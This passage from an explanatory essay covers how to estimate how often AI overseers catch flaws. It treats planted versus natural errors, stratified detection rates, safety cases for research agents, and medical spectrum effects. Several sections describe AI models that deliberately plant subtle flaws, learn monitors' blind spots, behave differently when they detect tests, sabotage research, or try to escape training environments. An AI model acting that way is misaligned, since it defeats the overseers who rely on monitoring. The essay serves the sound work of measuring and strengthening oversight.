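A cautious developer who skips these distinctions and always quotes the worst-case rate is assuming that the planted flaws are harder than all natural ones, that the red team has left out no natural kind, and that too low an estimate does no harm. The first two assumptions are needed to infer that an overseer which catches 20% of the hardest flaws will catch at least 20% of any others.

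Planted flaws can be easier to catch than natural ones. The AI reviewers of hardware designs missed fewer planted bugs than real ones, and a weak red team could plant easier flaws without realising it. The best reply is that the developer often needs much less than the full assumption. To claim that the overseer catches at least 20% of natural errors, the developer only needs natural errors to be no harder than the planted ones on average, even if some are much harder. The red team can also add every natural error known to have escaped detection, so that its collection is at least as hard as the failures already on record. This reply works for claims about averages, but in a high-stakes setting, one natural error that is harder than anything in the collection may be enough to cause the harm.

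Leaving out a kind of error has a similar effect. At Google, about 14% of the bugs had no obvious small edit that could have stood in for them. Suppose a red team leaves out a kind with that share of a model's errors, and the overseer never catches it. The guaranteed rate for all natural errors falls from 20% to 17%, which would hardly change anyone's plans. But in a set of 200 errors, all 28 of that kind would escape, and if they were the severe ones, the guarantee would have hidden most of the danger. The worst-case rate would fall to zero. A developer can list the kinds that nobody tried and limit the safety claim to the rest.

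The assumption about cost is the weakest. If a developer rejects the overseer because of its 20% score and has nothing to replace it, all 200 ordinary errors go undetected instead of 30. Adding oversight also costs money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also expected staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely critical breach was false. That policy may well be right for a model that could attack other companies, but it would be an expensive way to catch errors in routine reports.

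Making an overseer more sensitive to hard flaws usually causes more false alarms. If a developer lowers the overseer's threshold and its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 10%, 9,800 sound outputs will produce 980 false alarms instead of 98. People who have to check every alert may start to dismiss them too quickly, which would make the whole system less safe.

A defender of worst-case tests can answer that these costs are limited, while the cost of a catastrophe may not be. If a needless pause costs £1 million and the failure it might prevent would cost £1 billion, the pause is worthwhile whenever it has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing that failure. This is a good reason to use worst-case results when deciding how much access to give a model that might be working against its developer, but it doesn't make 160 a sensible forecast of how many ordinary errors will go undetected.

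### Using the representative rate for everything

The opposite argument is that developers should use results from a representative mix for every decision, because the mix consists of errors that models really make and its results are therefore realistic. This assumes that the model does not choose its errors, that the mix is stable, and that the total harm is the sum of the harms from individual errors.

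A model that chooses its errors can make almost any average detection rate irrelevant. In the earlier example, a model that introduced only subtle flaws would lower the rate from 85% to 20%. Some evidence suggests that current models can do this. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model's behaviour that such models can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them.

In principle, a fair sample of a scheming model's work would include its deliberate flaws in the right proportion, and this is the best defence of the representative test. But if the model plants a flaw in one of every 100,000 outputs, the tester needs about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of sampling even one. Whoever labels the sample then has to recognise a flaw that the model has disguised as sound work. The model might also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. RBC-Ukraine reports that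 OpenAI sees this as a separate problem, because more capable models detect signs of an artificial setting and change their behaviour.

The mix of errors also changes when developers replace or retrain the model. The natural response is to keep sampling, as OpenAI does with its random 5%, and update the estimate. This applies Christiano's reasoning about retraining to measurement, and it has the same limit. It works only if the damage done before the next sample is tolerable, so the developer has to know how fast the mix can change as well as what it is now.

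Harms add up when each escaped error does modest damage, largely separate from the damage done by the others. Thirty wrong figures in thirty internal reports do about thirty times the damage of one. Averages can mislead when a few errors do most of the harm. Suppose one flaw in 10,000 does a million times as much damage as an ordinary flaw. Those rare flaws raise the average damage per flaw about a hundredfold, but a sample of 200 flaws has only a 2% chance of including one. In the other 98% of samples, the average harm will look about 100 times smaller than it is.

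A developer could reply by rating each flaw's severity and weighting the results accordingly. This improves the test when severe flaws are common enough to sample. If they are too rare, someone has to search for them deliberately, and the test is no longer representative.

Small harms can also add up. Christiano imagines a society in which safeguards make every big change slow, so that no single decision by an AI system can do much damage. Things could still deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand what the systems are doing. An overseer that misses 15% of errors on a representative test would probably be adequate in that society if the missed errors are unrelated, but might not be if it always misses errors that push in the same direction.

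### What safety cases claim about monitoring

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and AI developers have begun to adopt them. Because a safety case has to connect each claim to its evidence, readers can use it to check whether detection results support the claims developers base on them.

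Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They focus on sabotage, such as faked data or false conclusions. The developer trains the agent through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who is right. The agent then works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developer resets the data centre after each run.

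Buhl and colleagues first try to show that training leaves the agent with errors in, on average, at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its outputs, and that continued training keeps the rate below that limit during use. Nobody knows which errors the judges will miss or what those errors will do, so they then treat each remaining error as if an adversary had chosen it to do the most harm. The safety case still succeeds if sabotage takes at least $Z$ bad actions and the agent can't make that many in one run.

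Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. If errors occur independently, the agent takes 10 bad actions per run on average and reaches 20 in about 0.3% of runs. But a limit on the average still allows errors to cluster. Over 100 runs, it allows 1,000 bad actions, enough for 20 in each of 50 runs. The case therefore needs a limit that holds within each run, or evidence that the agent can't concentrate its errors in the runs where they matter. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate.

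The developer also uses the final paper only if it passes all of several debates. If each debate independently caught a false paper 85% of the time, three debates would let 0.3% of false papers through. But if all three judges had the same bias, they could all pass the same false paper. Trial debates on questions with known answers could show how often the judges are wrong, though Buhl and colleagues note that results from a subject such as mathematics may not carry over to questions where nobody can check the answer.

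They say explicitly that the case works only in low-stakes settings. If one bad action is enough to cause serious harm, the requirement for $Z$ of them offers no protection, and retraining comes too late. They suggest that human judges may miss severe errors less often, so that the errors that escape are mostly harmless, but they haven't shown this. They also say that current techniques can't yet support a strong version of the argument. The Alignment Research Center is pursuing a different approach to high-stakes failures. It hopes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe from the algorithms inside the model, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. If this works, it would avoid having to wait for rare failures to appear in a sample.

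OpenAI published its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall (detection rate) and a system that can alert a person and pause the training run automatically.

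A requirement for high recall is incomplete unless it specifies which flaws the overseer must catch. The overseer that catches 85% of ordinary failures and 20% of the hardest ones would meet an 80% threshold only on the ordinary ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists backtesting and worst-case stress tests among the guidelines' measures. Backtesting on past incidents can show that a known failure would not go unnoticed again, while stress tests give evidence about what a model could do if it chose its actions to cause harm.

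Mowshowitz doubts that even the complete list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also like OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This would also improve the evidence about overseers, because a developer that records only successful attempts leaves the blocked ones out of its sample of natural failures, which biases any detection rate based on that sample.

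By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the restricted training environments, which tests containment against roughly the level of skill it has to withstand. For the monitors, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three kinds of evidence: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal activity, and red-teaming. The audits are best suited to estimating how many ordinary failures the monitors miss, while red-teaming is best suited to estimating how many deliberate ones they miss.

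OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) distinguishes fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial audits of its models. According to RBC-Ukraine, the company says an adversarial audit's results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. The same limits apply to a worst-case test of an overseer.

Outside assessors have started to examine such claims separately. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month project at OpenAI in which Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests and red-teaming can bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

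The claim that no model has attempted subversion depends heavily on how likely the monitors are to catch an attempt. Suppose they have raised no alarm during internal use. If they catch 85% of attempts, there is only about a 2% chance that they would have missed two independent attempts. If they catch 20%, there is a 5.5% chance that they would have missed as many as 13. The relevant detection rate is the one for a model that is trying to hide its subversion, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well worst-case tests measure that rate.

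## Reporting by stratum and converting from one mix to another

A developer may want to know how often an overseer catches ordinary errors, deliberate flaws, and the errors of an unfinished model. Building a separate test for each would take a lot of work. One test set can inform all three estimates if the tester reports a detection rate for each stratum, because anyone can then weight those rates by the mix they care about.

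### Choosing strata and grading the flaws

The tester should define the strata before running the overseer. Suppose the overseer catches 19 of 20 obvious flaws, and the tester then looks at the one it missed and decides that it was a moderate flaw. The rate for obvious flaws rises from 95% to 100%, and in the example below, this change would raise the estimate of ordinary performance from 85% to 88%. The tester may be sincere, but the result is still biased because people rarely recheck the flaws that the overseer caught. Similarly, in medical research, Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that choosing the cut-off for a positive result after seeing the data can exaggerate a test's accuracy, especially in small studies.

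Reviewers other than the overseer under test have to grade how subtle each flaw is. If "subtle" meant "missed by this overseer", every overseer would score zero on subtle flaws. A less obvious form of this problem occurs in the stomach biopsies that Lunet and colleagues studied. The pathologists could grade the density only of infections they had seen, so the 32 infections they missed in Mozambique have no grade. Nobody can therefore calculate from these data how often the pathologists detect a mild infection.

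*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which tests models on rewritten questions, grades each original question by the average score of all the models in the study, so that the grade reflects the question rather than one model's habits. A tester of overseers can do the same, but should leave out the overseer whose rate they want to estimate. *RTLReviewBench* includes a set of 22 hard designs, on each of which at least 6 of its 12 models made a mistake, and recommends this set only for future models. The original 12 models' scores on it would be biased because the designs were chosen based on those models' mistakes.

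Testers can also grade tasks by what they demand instead of by who fails at them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates questions from 0 to 5 on scales such as how much natural science they require, then plots a model's success rate at each level. A tester could rate planted flaws and natural errors on the same scales without waiting for anyone's results. But a flaw can require little knowledge and still be easy to overlook, so the tester should check that the detection rate falls as the rating rises.

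Grades based on reviewers' results will be noisy. Suppose ten reference reviewers read each flaw, and the tester calls it obvious if at least eight catch it and subtle if at most three do. A flaw that half of all reviewers would catch belongs in the moderate stratum, but it will be graded obvious or subtle about 23% of the time. Using the same reviewers and cut-offs for natural errors makes this noise matter less, because similar flaws are then misgraded about equally often in both sets.

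Testers should rate a flaw's severity separately from its subtlety. Zubeldia and colleagues used one scale for both, and its order did not match how often reviewers caught the errors they call general issues. In the machine-learning papers, the more capable reviewers caught 71% of the general issues labelled subtle, 45% of those labelled clear and 81% of those labelled blatant. The "subtle" ones were trivial slips such as typos, which are easier to spot than a results section that contradicts the methods. With two ratings, many of the typos would count as obvious and harmless. The tester could also report results for severe flaws alone. If 40 of 120 subtle flaws are severe and the overseer catches 4 of those 40, it catches 10% of the severe, subtle flaws, even if it catches 20% of subtle flaws overall.

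Every extra distinction leaves fewer flaws in each group. Five types of flaw, three levels of subtlety and two of severity make 30 groups, so a set of 200 flaws would have fewer than seven per group on average. *CoEval* (2026), a method for generating benchmarks, divides the items almost evenly between groups and reports how many each group actually received. This keeps rare groups from disappearing, but they can still be small. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Caroline Elie and Joël Coste recommend regression over separate analyses of small groups, since it uses all the data to estimate the effect of each characteristic. But regression requires an assumption about how the effects combine, for example that subtlety lowers the odds of detection by the same factor for every type of flaw.

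### One test set, several detection rates

Suppose a red team builds a test set of 200 flaws, most of them subtle, and the overseer from the first example reviews it. The intervals use the Wilson method, which works better than a simple margin of error when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

| Stratum | Flaws | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 19 | **95%** | 76% to 99% |
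| Moderate | 60 | 42 | **70%** | 57% to 80% |
| Subtle | 120 | 24 | **20%** | 14% to 28% |

The raw score is 85 out of 200, or 42.5%. It applies to the red team's chosen mix of 10% obvious, 30% moderate and 60% subtle flaws, which is unlikely to match any model's errors. But we can use the three separate rates to answer several other questions. The standard errors in the next table show roughly how far off each estimate is likely to be because the test had a limited number of flaws.

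| What the claim is about | Obvious / moderate / subtle | Detection rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current model's ordinary errors | 70% / 25% / 5% | **85%** | 3.7 points |
| A new model with subtler errors | 50% / 35% / 15% | **75%** | 3.2 points |
| Errors that a similar reviewer has already missed | 23% / 50% / 27% | **62.5%** | 3.3 points |
| Subtle flaws only | 0% / 0% / 100% | **20%** | 3.7 points |

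For the new model, the developer only has to sample its errors and sort them into strata, without running the overseer again. The third row covers the errors in the ordinary mix that a first reviewer with the same detection rates would miss. The true detection rate is lower if the two reviewers share blind spots. The last row is an average, so a claim about the hardest flaw still needs results for individual flaws.

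### Why a hard test set says little about ordinary errors

The estimate of 85% has a standard error of 3.7 points, although the test had 200 flaws. If stratum $i$ has $n_i$ flaws in the test and a share $w_i$ of the mix that the claim concerns, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 \, \frac{d_i(1-d_i)}{n_i}}.$$

For the ordinary mix, the sum under the square root is 0.001164 + 0.000219 + 0.000003 = 0.001386. The 20 obvious flaws contribute 84% of it and alone would give a standard error of 3.4 points. The 120 subtle flaws contribute almost nothing.

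This is because obvious flaws make up 70% of the ordinary mix but only 10% of the test, so each one represents many natural errors. If the overseer had missed one more obvious flaw, the estimate would have fallen by 3.5 points, from 85% to 81.5%, whereas one more missed subtle flaw would have lowered it by only 0.04 points. A test with only 68 flaws, divided between the strata in the same proportions as the ordinary mix, would have given an equally precise estimate.

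Even a standard error of 3.7 points looks a little too small. The usual margin of about two standard errors gives a range from 78% to 92%. But with 19 catches out of 20, the true rate for obvious flaws could be much further below 95% than above it. Combining the Wilson intervals for the three strata gives a range from about 72% to 89%.

The opposite design has the opposite weakness, as a comparison of three sets of 200 flaws shows.

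| Obvious / moderate / subtle flaws | Standard error, ordinary errors | Standard error, subtle flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 60 / 120 (mostly subtle) | 3.7 points | **3.7 points** |
| 140 / 50 / 10 (ordinary proportions) | **2.2 points** | 12.6 points |
| 67 / 67 / 66 (even split) | 2.3 points | 4.9 points |

An even split estimates ordinary performance nearly as well as the ordinary proportions do, and it estimates performance on subtle flaws far better. A tester who already has the first set can improve it with little effort, since obvious flaws are usually the easiest to make. Adding 80 obvious flaws would cut the standard error for ordinary errors from 3.7 points to 2.1, while adding 80 subtle ones would leave it at 3.7.

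### When the conversion fails

Adding flaws to the test reduces sampling error, but it can't correct a conversion based on wrong assumptions. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) formally states two of these assumptions for scores that describe a model in deployment. Every kind of item in deployment must also occur in the test, and items of one kind must give the same distribution of results in both. The tester also has to know how common each kind is.

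A test that leaves out some kind of natural error can't measure how often the overseer catches that kind. The tester can look for missing kinds by sorting a sample of natural errors into the strata and counting those that fit none of them. A catch-all "other" stratum doesn't solve this, because the planted flaws in it may have nothing in common with the natural errors.

Flaws in the same stratum may also differ in difficulty. Zubeldia and colleagues planted citation errors by the same rules in two fields. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 18% of them in the astrophysics papers and 58% in the machine-learning papers. If a tester had measured only the astrophysics rates and reweighted them to the shares of errors in machine learning, the estimate for citation errors would have been 40 points too low. The rates differed partly because general knowledge of the field was enough to expose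 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Splitting the stratum by whether general knowledge was enough would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The models also caught more of the machine-learning errors that seemed to require reading the cited paper, probably because they knew that literature better.

Planted flaws can also contain clues that natural errors lack. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI reviewers of research papers, people read 50 contradictions that a model had planted. They judged that 34% did not fit with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Every reviewing system did worse on real mistakes than on the planted contradictions. The awkward wording may have helped the systems, but real mistakes are also more varied, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

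The share of natural errors in each stratum is the hardest part to get right, because annotators miss subtle errors too. Suppose they find every obvious error, 90% of the moderate ones and half of the subtle ones, and report shares of 70%, 25% and 5%. The true shares are then about 65%, 26% and 9%, and the overseer's detection rate on natural errors is 82% rather than the 85% calculated from the reported shares. If the annotators find only a fifth of the subtle errors, the detection rate is 74%. Sampling error in the shares matters less, since estimating them from a random sample of 200 correctly classified errors raises the standard error of the final estimate only from 3.7 to 3.9 percentage points.

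When the shares are uncertain, the tester can show how the result changes under different shares. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) does this for a score that combines four benchmarks with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. It recalculates the score with equal weights and with weights that favour particular tasks, and treats the original score as an example of one possible use. In the overseer example, each percentage point that moves from obvious to subtle flaws lowers the estimate by 0.75 points, so readers can easily adjust the estimate to their own guess about the shares.

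An error in the strata's shares may not change which of two overseers is chosen. When *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 language models on questions from 57 subjects, the scores changed but the ranking did not. The same can't be assumed for other models or subjects, since the rankings of CriticGPT and of methods for ordering software tests did change when the flaws changed.

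### Comparing planted and natural flaws in one stratum

The tester can check the assumption about difficulty directly. The reference reviewers grade a set of natural errors by the same rules as the planted flaws, and the overseer then reviews both kinds from one stratum, mixed together and unlabeled. Ideally, each planted flaw is paired with a natural one in similar work, as in the hardware designs that each had a real bug and a planted one.

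The reference reviewers find the two groups about equally hard, so a remaining difference reflects something about this overseer. It may have learned to recognise signs of planting. It may also share blind spots with the model that made the natural errors, and if so, another overseer could show no difference. Testers therefore have to repeat the check for each overseer and, after a major change, for each model whose work it reviews.

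The obvious stratum should come first for a claim about ordinary errors, and the subtle stratum for a claim about hidden flaws. Suppose the overseer catches natural errors 10 points less often than planted ones in a single stratum. For a claim about ordinary errors, the overall estimate is then too high by 7 points if that stratum is the obvious one, 2.5 points if it is the moderate one, and 0.5 points if it is the subtle one.

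With 100 planted and 100 natural flaws in a stratum, the margin of error on the difference between their detection rates is about 6 points if the overseer catches 95% of flaws, and about 13 points if it catches 70%. Finding "no significant difference" with a much smaller sample would mean little. If the natural flaws are harder to detect, the tester should use the detection rate on natural flaws for claims about ordinary work and the rate on planted flaws for tracking changes in the overseer.

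### Spectrum effects in medicine

A medical test's accuracy can differ between groups of patients, which researchers call a *spectrum effect*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are a matter of degree. Tests go wrong most often near the border between healthy and ill, so a test looks more accurate on a group with few borderline patients.

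They give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of infections and gives false alarms for 3% of the other patients. In a second study, of the general population, it detects 72% of infections and gives false alarms for 8% of people without one. If 10% of a doctor's patients with these symptoms have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first study, but only 50% according to the second. The doctor can't remove this difference by correcting for how common infections are, since both calculations already use 10%.

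The hospital study used a case-control design, in which researchers recruit people known to be ill separately from people known to be healthy. Pavlou and colleagues say this design usually compares "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". An overseer test that combines blatant planted flaws with clean, routine work has the same weakness. Pavlou and colleagues report that Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies of diagnostic tests and found that case-control designs overestimated performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from a single population.

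The review measured performance by the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people. This ratio can triple without the detection rate tripling. A test with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 9, so its ratio is 36. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, raising the detection rate to about 92% would triple the ratio. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) later supported the general finding. It found consistent evidence that case-control designs and the severity of disease affect measured accuracy, and that most such effects are stronger for the detection rate than for false alarms.

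The pattern also appears outside medicine. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory test of police examiners who judge whether a person has taken drugs. The examiners were less accurate at the lower dose of every drug given at two doses, but the study highlighted results for doses three and six times the usual prescription.

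Elie and Coste call any difference between groups in the detection or false-alarm rate a *spectrum effect*. They call it a *spectrum bias* if it also changes the *likelihood ratios*, which measure how much a result should change a doctor's belief that the patient is ill. For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

Smear tests for cervical disease in 1,781 women illustrate this. In referral clinics, where most patients had the disease, doctors reading the tests detected 93% of cases, compared with 70% at routine screening. But they gave false alarms for 40% of healthy women in the clinics and only 6% at screening. A positive result therefore multiplied the odds of disease by about 12 at screening and by only 2.3 in the clinics. The doctors knew each woman's history, which probably made them quicker to see disease in clinic patients. When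 pathologists reread the tests without this information, the gap narrowed, and after adjustment for other factors, the setting no longer clearly affected the likelihood ratios.

Suppose an overseer catches 80% of flaws in code with 8% false alarms, and 40% of flaws in reports with 4% false alarms. The likelihood ratio for a flag is 10 in both cases, so if flaws are equally common in code and reports, a flag is equally good evidence of a flaw in either. But the overseer misses three times the share of flaws in reports, and the absence of a flag is weaker evidence that a report is sound. The likelihood ratios for positive and negative results together determine the detection and false-alarm rates, so a spectrum effect always changes at least one of the ratios. The change matters in practice only if it is large enough to affect a decision. A developer who counts missed flaws needs the detection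 rate for each stratum, and someone who decides how to respond to flags also needs the false-alarm rate for each.

How testers handle unclear verdicts also affects the results. Pavlou and colleagues advise against dropping patients with ambiguous test results, because this leaves mainly the clear cases. They recommend counting an ambiguous result as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if not. A tester can do the same when an overseer answers "not sure", or report those answers separately if the developer has someone to follow them up.

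### Why a blended figure misleads

With rates for both ordinary and deliberate flaws, it is tempting to combine them into one. Suppose the overseer catches 85% of ordinary errors and 20% of deliberate flaws, and the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that flaws are deliberate. The blended rate is

$$0.99 \times 85\% + 0.01 \times 20\% = 84.35\%.$$

The blended rate is only 0.65 points below the ordinary rate, much less than the standard error of 3.7 points. A reader who sees only the blended rate can't tell that the overseer misses four out of five deliberate flaws. The blended rate would range only from 84.15% if the overseer caught no deliberate flaws to 85.15% if it caught them all.

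The blended rate may not describe any situation that could occur, either. If the 1% is the chance that the model as a whole is working against its developer, the overseer will catch about 85% of the flaws if the model isn't doing so and about 20% if it is. Out of 200 flaws, the overseer would miss about 30 or about 160, but the blended rate implies 31.

To make one decision, a developer has to combine the two kinds of flaw, but the quantity to combine is expected damage rather than the detection rate. Suppose a deliberate flaw does 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary error. The expected damage per flaw from misses is then 0.99 × 0.15 × 1 ≈ 0.15 from ordinary errors and 0.01 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 8 from deliberate flaws, so deliberate flaws account for 98% of the total. If a better overseer caught 80% of deliberate flaws instead of 20%, the expected damage would fall by almost three-quarters,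 while the blended detection rate would rise from 84.35% to 84.95%.
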